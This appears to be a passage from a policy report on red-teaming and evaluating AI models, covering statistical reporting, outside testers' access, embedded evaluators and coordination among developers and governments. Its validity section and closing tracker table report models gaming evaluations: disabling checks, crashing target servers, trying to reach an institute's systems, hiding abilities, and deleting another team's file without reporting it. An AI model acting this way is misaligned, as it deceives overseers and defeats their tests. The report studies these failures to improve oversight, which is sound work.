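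Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. A model that complies with 30% of hacking requests and 10% of weapons requests is not necessarily better protected against weapons misuse, since the hacking requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red-teaming needs no rate, since a team looking for unknown failures can describe what it found.

### What NIST's statistical models add

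*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) addresses a related problem in benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a particular set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark might happen to contain unusually easy questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* explains.

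The same distinction applies to the email assistant. The testers achieved 9 of these 40 goals, a count that requires no statistical model. If the 40 are a fair sample of similar goals, the 95% range for the success rate on such goals is roughly 12% to 38%.

NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a model's ability and the difficulty of each question together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this type of model to compare human and AI reviewers of scientific papers. In a simple form:

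log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

For a benchmark, p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability, and u is how easy the question is. The method treats u as a random draw from a bell curve. For a red team, p would be the chance that an attack succeeds, a would be the model's general vulnerability, and u would be how easy the goal is. If a is −4, an average goal has a 1.8% chance of success, while an easier goal with a u of 2 has a 12% chance.

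Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions were reasonable, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower ranges of uncertainty. It also showed how much of the variation came from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results were more consistent on each table problem but varied more from one table problem to another.

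Knowing how failures are spread across goals could help a developer decide what to fix. An assistant that always fails on two of 40 goals may need two specific repairs, whereas one that occasionally fails on all 40 has a more general weakness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents and recommends running each task several times. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times.

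The method carries over fairly well to fixed sets of attacks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied mixed models to safety benchmarks, with a separate term for each prompt. The method is less suitable for human attackers who adapt, because their tenth attempt is not just a repeat of the first. A red team could add a term for each attacker's skill, but its goals would still not be a random sample of all possible goals, because it usually chooses ones that are important or likely to work. The bell curve may also be a poor guide to the rare, very easy goal that a determined attacker will eventually find. The statistical model can't correct for a judge's errors unless someone includes them in it. For human red-teaming, reporting raw counts and a simple range is often more honest than fitting a complicated model to a few successes.

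### Threats to validity

A precise estimate is not useful if the model behaves differently during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models can recognise tests, warns that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. But in another episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test, decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Model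 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and others in which it had little effect on their answers.

Evaluators can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during normal use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. A much higher rate in evaluations suggests that the tests are unrealistic. A low rate proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

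Models can also cheat. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, CAISI, December 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. It distinguishes "solution contamination", such as finding a walkthrough of a hacking challenge online, from "grader gaming", such as disabling the checks in a coding test. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal hacking benchmarks, models succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. For the cheating found on two other benchmarks, the figures were between 0.1% and 0.3%. NIST (2025) adds that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that stick to the intended task.

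UK AISI has since found more of this behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When a configuration error made one test impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute therefore has people review the full transcripts before it publishes capability results.

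The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but publishing all three shows readers how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

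Contaminated test data is another problem. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions or on a published set of attacks, the model may score higher without handling new questions or attacks any better. Chouldechova and colleagues note that running an identical test on the old and new versions of a model doesn't solve this. NIST's model evaluation programme keeps its test data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

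Weak elicitation, unlike cheating, makes a model seem less capable than it is. Testers who don't give a model the tools to run code, for example, may wrongly conclude that it can't exploit a software flaw. A model can also hide what it knows by giving a false answer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which frontier models' dishonest responses fooled every monitor that checked only their output. Testers need an expert to recognize when a convincing weapons recipe is useless.

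### What a report should contain

The table shows, with illustrative figures, how a team could report its test of the email assistant. The developer should receive the full version. The last column lists what to leave out of the public version.

| Item | Example entry | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Release candidate 3, with mailbox tools and the May system prompt" | Confidential system settings |
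| Scope | "Malicious users and planted emails; attachments not tested" | Usually nothing |
| Effort | "12 testers, each making 10 attempts at each of 40 goals, over three weeks" | Usually nothing |
| Access | "Testers had a full description of the filters but not the model's files" | The description of the filters |
| Success criterion | "An action the user did not authorise, confirmed by two people" | Details that would help an attacker avoid detection |
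| Raw counts | "24 of 4,800 attempts, 9 of 40 goals, 5 of 12 testers" | Working attacks and dangerous outputs |
| Uncertainty | "95% range of 12% to 38% for similar goals" | Usually nothing |
| Failures to elicit | "The assistant rarely opened calendar invitations, so we may have missed attacks that use them" | Promising leads for attackers |
| Fixes and retests | "After a new filter, all 24 old attacks failed, but 6 of 4,800 new attempts worked" | Weaknesses that remain |

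Raw counts matter because they let readers calculate whichever rate they need. Retesting with new attacks also matters, because the fix would have looked perfect against the old attacks alone.

The report should also describe how serious the failures were. The Princeton researchers warn that an average score treats an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted database. They support releasing transcripts, which NIST's draft on automated benchmarks describes as an emerging practice. In the researchers' customer-service tests, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, which final scores would not have revealed. A team that can't publish its transcripts should still keep detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

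The developer needs the working attacks to reproduce and fix the problem. A government needs them in fewer cases, such as when they produce credible weapons instructions or threaten important public systems. It doesn't need every rude reply or customers' emails. If an attack also works on other companies' models, those companies may need a warning.

### Reproducibility and dangerous details

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check. A company may announce that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests without publishing the requests or the scoring rules. Another may report that a red team got no dangerous help with weapons from its model, but not explain what level of help would have counted as dangerous. Outsiders can't tell whether these results reflect a safe model or an easy test.

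Under one proposal, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would require researchers to list each safety claim with its scope and supporting evidence. The evidence would be public by default. If publishing it would create a serious risk, independent experts would review it in confidence. If confidential review were also impossible, the researchers could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

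Publishing a working attack can help attackers, which is a serious concern when the weakness has no complete fix or the attack also works on other models. Publication can also contaminate a test. NIST suggests that benchmark designers could share solutions only on request.

Confidential review avoids some of these risks but creates others. Few people are qualified to review a test of biological weapons, and many of them have ties to AI companies. Each additional reviewer also makes a leak more likely. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to exclude anyone who has worked with the company in the past five years and to record who sees the material. They would start with no more than five papers a year, which shows how limited reviewing capacity is. Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites.

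These objections justify withholding attack prompts, dangerous outputs and details of unfixed flaws, but they hardly justify withholding the number of attempts, the success criterion or the judge's error rate, which are of little use to an attacker. Researchers can often publish more about older models. Wan and colleagues, for example, plan to release their model responses, judge verdicts and human labels, with a warning about the content. For a current model with an unfixed flaw, a second team could repeat the test confidentially and publish its own counts without revealing the attack.

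## Access, independence and legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers can check a developer's red-teaming results only if the developer gives them enough access and lets them publish their findings. Those who test without an invitation get less access and may also lose their accounts or be sued.

### Six kinds of access

The kind of access a tester has determines which conclusions they can draw. Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text a model generates while working on a problem.

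| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a customer can cause a particular failure | Whether a failed attack met a safeguard or a gap in the model's knowledge |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do if its protections fail | How well the protections work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote about cheating or hiding an ability | Reasoning the model did not write down |
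| Weights | What a thief could do by retraining the model | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal documents and records | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff | Where to look for problems the documents omit | Whether people remember correctly |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples of several kinds of access for outside testers. Specialists in biology and hacking tested models with and without safeguards. Other testers read reasoning traces, which helped them spot models that were deliberately underperforming.

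A model's weights are of limited use to a tester without a lot of computing power. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and changed the final procedure in response to their feedback.

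Documents can reveal errors that testers would not find by prompting a model. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative in a survey about the use of its model. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate, but other evidence led it to agree that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

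The six kinds of access can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a tester with the weights but no internal records can't tell whether the company's monitoring was switched on last month.

### Why the public interface is not enough

A successful attack through the public interface proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because the tester can't see why the attack didn't work. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Casper and others argue that a rigorous audit requires more than sending prompts and reading replies.

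Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even good access to a finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons. A model may do damage while the company uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

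The interface is still the right place to test some threats. A stranger who sends a malicious message to an email assistant has no access to the model's weights, so a red team simulating that attack doesn't need access to them either.

Developers have good reasons to limit deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive. Theft of the weights would be worse. But these are mostly arguments for supervising testers, who can experiment with the weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy. Supervision protects trade secrets less well, because a tester who reads about a training method will still know it afterwards.

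### What makes a tester independent

Independence depends on who pays the testers, who chooses their questions, who decides whether they can publish, and who can remove parts of their report.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Such terms rule out the most direct form of financial pressure, but a tester who needs another contract next year still has a reason to soften criticism.

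Control over the questions can matter as much as money, since testers rarely find harms that nobody asked them to look for.

OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts show how much control a developer can keep over publication. Testers needed written approval before publishing and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. A tester who was refused permission to publish details of a dangerous flaw might therefore have been unable to mention the refusal. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular.

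A right to redact is milder than a veto, but redactions can still remove evidence that readers need. Testers should at least be free to say what kind of material is missing and how its absence affects their conclusions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and relies instead on individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI.

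Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides what falls into the categories.

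These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked for METR under an earlier agreement and saw only the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions.

In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

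The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October.

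METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

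METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a regulator can penalise a bank and the bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

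### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. The table draws on the organisations' own descriptions, some of them quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

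| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI's general principles allow time for fixes and requests for redactions |
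| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, reasoning traces and selected tests | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models.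 The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR has more control over its questions because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than an independent audit.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

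Critics still think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

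By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of the assessment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Apollo's account is right, the pilot could end with a careful report on a small part of the question. But if the contract's terms had been confidential, the public might not have heard about the dispute at all.

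### Testing without sharing secrets

Sometimes the tester and the developer each have something they want to keep secret. Suppose a government institute wants to test a developer's unreleased model with 200 secret questions about virology. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the institute fears that the developer will train the model on its questions.

A secure enclave can let an institute test a developer's model without receiving the weights or showing the developer its questions. The enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The two sides first agree on a program that asks the questions and grades the answers. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the program, so each side can confirm that the enclave is running the agreed version. The institute then sends its encrypted questions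 to the enclave, and the developer sends its encrypted weights. The enclave releases only the agreed result, such as "61% correct".

The method has several weaknesses. The developer could load a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Testers could detect this if the developer also committed to a fingerprint of the weights and they could check the released model against that fingerprint. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract data from some enclaves. An enclave that releases only a score is also of little use to a human red team, which needs to read each reply before deciding what to try next.

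Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that a result came from a particular model. Creating such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so it is expensive for large models.

Simpler methods rely more on trust. OpenAI has offered some testers "zero-data retention", under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential reviews at a network of approved hosts. In the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes, testers instead get access to the company's secrets on premises and devices that it controls. This works better for open-ended investigation, but it gives the company more opportunity to learn the testers' methods.

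### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

People outside a company find many of the flaws in its models. But the company's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from a criminal who does the same. The company may close the researcher's account, which can end a study halfway through. It may also sue for breach of its terms of use, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

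In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne says in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). A researcher who tests a chatbot for discrimination, for example, isn't necessarily looking for a security flaw.

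A safe harbour is a company's advance promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. HackerOne introduced one for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them, and they can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. The framework is voluntary, so it offers no protection against a company that hasn't adopted it. A company that promises not to sue may still close a researcher's account, so guidance should cover both legal action and account access.

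Companies' own rules can be too narrow for red-teaming. Johnson reports that Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One careful demonstration is enough for a hole in a website, but a researcher who wants to know whether a jailbreak works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand has to keep going after the first success. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication, though it supports their right to publish. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of red-teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, which gives them permission to test but leaves the choice of work to OpenAI.

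The main risk of a safe harbour is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Clear conditions can reduce this risk. They could require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, report serious flaws promptly and keep dangerous outputs private. Someone who steals customer records or demands money would break these conditions and lose the protection. The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry security experts, has urged a US government task force to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations.

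### What guidance should require

Outside testers need enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's concern that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than earlier models. METR expected that more effort could have produced higher scores. Guidance could set a minimum of, say, four weeks for a major release, starting when the testers' access works. If the developer changes the model substantially during that time, the testers should get an extension.

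Access should depend on what the developer wants to claim. A company that says its model can't help with biological weapons should give testers a version without safeguards. If it says the model doesn't secretly work against it, testers need the reasoning traces and earlier versions from training. If it says staff monitor every internal use of the model, testers need records and interviews. A company that refuses this access should narrow its claim. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI's compatible principle that each safety claim should include the conditions it covers and its limits.

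Guidance should not let developers veto the publication of testers' findings. Developers need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but the delay should have a fixed limit, such as the 90 days common in software security. Developers should be able to redact only listed kinds of information, and an outside referee should settle disagreements. Testers should always be free to disclose their funding, the access they requested and what the company withheld. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions, so developers should also have to publish a response.

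One objection to strict terms is that they could favour the largest companies, which have security teams and lawyers to manage the process. A company with 15 employees would struggle to host six evaluators for four months, and its engineers would spend much of that time answering questions.

There is good reason to link the requirements for outside testing to a model's capabilities and the company's claims. Most small companies build products on other companies' models, so they have no weights or training records to share. Testing such a product may take a few days, a test account and a description of its tools. A contact address for reporting flaws and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers cost even less. A small company that trains a model able to help someone make a weapon is a harder case, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size. It should face the same requirements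 as a large developer, but public money or shared testing facilities could cover part of the cost.

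## Coordinating evaluations across developers

Each access deal in the previous section is a private arrangement between one developer and its testers, so results are hard to compare across deals. Governments, companies and outside testers have tried several ways to coordinate. These efforts have aimed to make results comparable across models, reduce duplicated work, or share warnings about flaws that affect several models.

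### What each aim requires

Suppose four developers each sell an email assistant like the one in earlier sections. A business choosing between them wants comparable results, so someone has to attack all four under stated conditions, score them by the same rules and publish the scores, none of which requires the developers to speak to each other.

Duplicated work mainly burdens developers and their testers. If three governments each want a month to test the same model for hacking skills, the developer's engineers may answer the same questions three times. To avoid this, the governments have to accept each other's results, so each needs enough evidence to trust them. *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, an announcement from Scale AI, which sells evaluations, describes one such arrangement, in which developers could test a model once and choose to share the results with a network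 of government institutes. Governments can also test together, as the US and British institutes did with an Anthropic model in 2024. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) describes that test as one of the first real signs of collaboration.

Developers have to warn each other about attacks quickly and confidentially. In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, one group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models. A developer that discovers such an attack should be able to send the other three a working example within a day, and none of them needs a score. This requires a contact at each company, rules on who may see the attack, and a date for making it public.

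The aims of coordinating evaluations can conflict. Publishing details so that others can check a comparison may reveal an attack that still works. If every government relies on one test to save effort, nobody may notice that the test is faulty.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has announced agreements with five frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

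In announcing the new agreements, NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March for its advisory committee list other terms. Developers waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to jailbreak their models, and CAISI shares results confidentially to help them improve their safeguards. Under separate agreements, organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio can give CAISI access to private benchmarks so that it doesn't have to build its own.

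NIST did not name the models behind the 40 evaluations or give the results. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* adds that the government did not reveal the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose after a worrying result. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if its weaknesses might appear in a public report. But this secrecy means the agreements do little to help outsiders compare American models. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models and has published evaluations of DeepSeek's.

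The agreements could be more useful for warning developers, because CAISI can test models from all five and could notice that an attack on one model also works on another. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but does not say whether CAISI may tell Google about a flaw it found in an OpenAI model. Guidance should settle this, at least for attacks that could cause serious harm.

### Pooling expertise in the TRAINS Taskforce

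Testing whether a model can help with nuclear, biological and computer attacks takes experts who usually work for different agencies. The US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring them together, with CAISI's predecessor as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Department of Defense and its National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

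Members contribute specialists, equipment and money, develop new tests, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Suppose a model with its safeguards removed explains how to tamper with the controls of a water treatment plant. CAISI's staff can try to get the best possible answer out of the model. An infrastructure specialist from Homeland Security can judge whether the method would work on a real plant, and someone from the National Security Agency can say whether capable attackers already know it. CAISI then passes the findings to the agencies that need them.

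This also saves the developer from negotiating with each agency separately. But the findings stay largely within one government, so foreign regulators and customers learn nothing from them.

### The International Network's joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint testing exercises. The US, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run in November 2024 described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The trial used a Llama model with downloadable weights, so no developer had to grant special access. The second tested safeguards in languages such as Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results.

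The third exercise, in 2025, was the largest and provides the most evidence about differences between testers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States did not, though the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

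For the first part, Singapore's institute gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, some contained hidden instructions from a third party, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. Staff at the participating institutes then read through the agents' actions and marked each task as a pass or a fail. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

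The people marking the tasks sometimes disagreed about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. For example, they differed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". Such choices can change the reported pass rate. Canada's team reports that the larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English, while France's team reports 60%. Leaving eight unclassifiable tasks out of the total would be enough to explain the gap.

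Institutes mostly marked results in their own languages, which makes differences between languages hard to interpret. Two AI judges also graded the agents and were generally more lenient than the human markers. They were stricter in Mandarin, which might reflect either the language or the people who marked it. Canada's team found that when the user's request was harmless, the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

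The hacking part was better designed to separate the effects of different test conditions. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia began with the same two models with downloadable weights, two sets of hacking challenges, ten attempts per challenge, and the same tools and limits. Each then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but barely affected the other's.

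The same test conditions affected the two models differently. On one set of challenges, faults in the test software, such as missing files, turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One model often gave up early, while the other usually kept going until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Doubling that limit hardly helped. The testers found all of this only by reading the transcripts, since it would not have shown up in a table of success rates.

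Joint exercises also raise the question of who counts as a tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking results to designing tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position can improve a test but may be unable to repeat it or check someone else's result.

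### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could complete the tests.

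The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's factual questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behavior is better depends on whether the user would prefer a wrong answer or none. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but o3 did well on this measure.

A rival is a useful tester because it has a motive to find flaws and brings tests that the developer has not trained against. The main benefit of the exercise was to show each company what its own tests had missed. It could not produce a reliable ranking, because the companies used different tests and each knew its own models better than its competitor's. That familiarity made it easier for a company to tell a real weakness from a badly worded prompt when testing its own models. The exercise also did not cover unreleased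 models, for which an early warning would have been most valuable.

### One outside body, many developers

Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company writes the scenarios itself, runs new models on them as they appear, and keeps the test items private.

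The most widely reported benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

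| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
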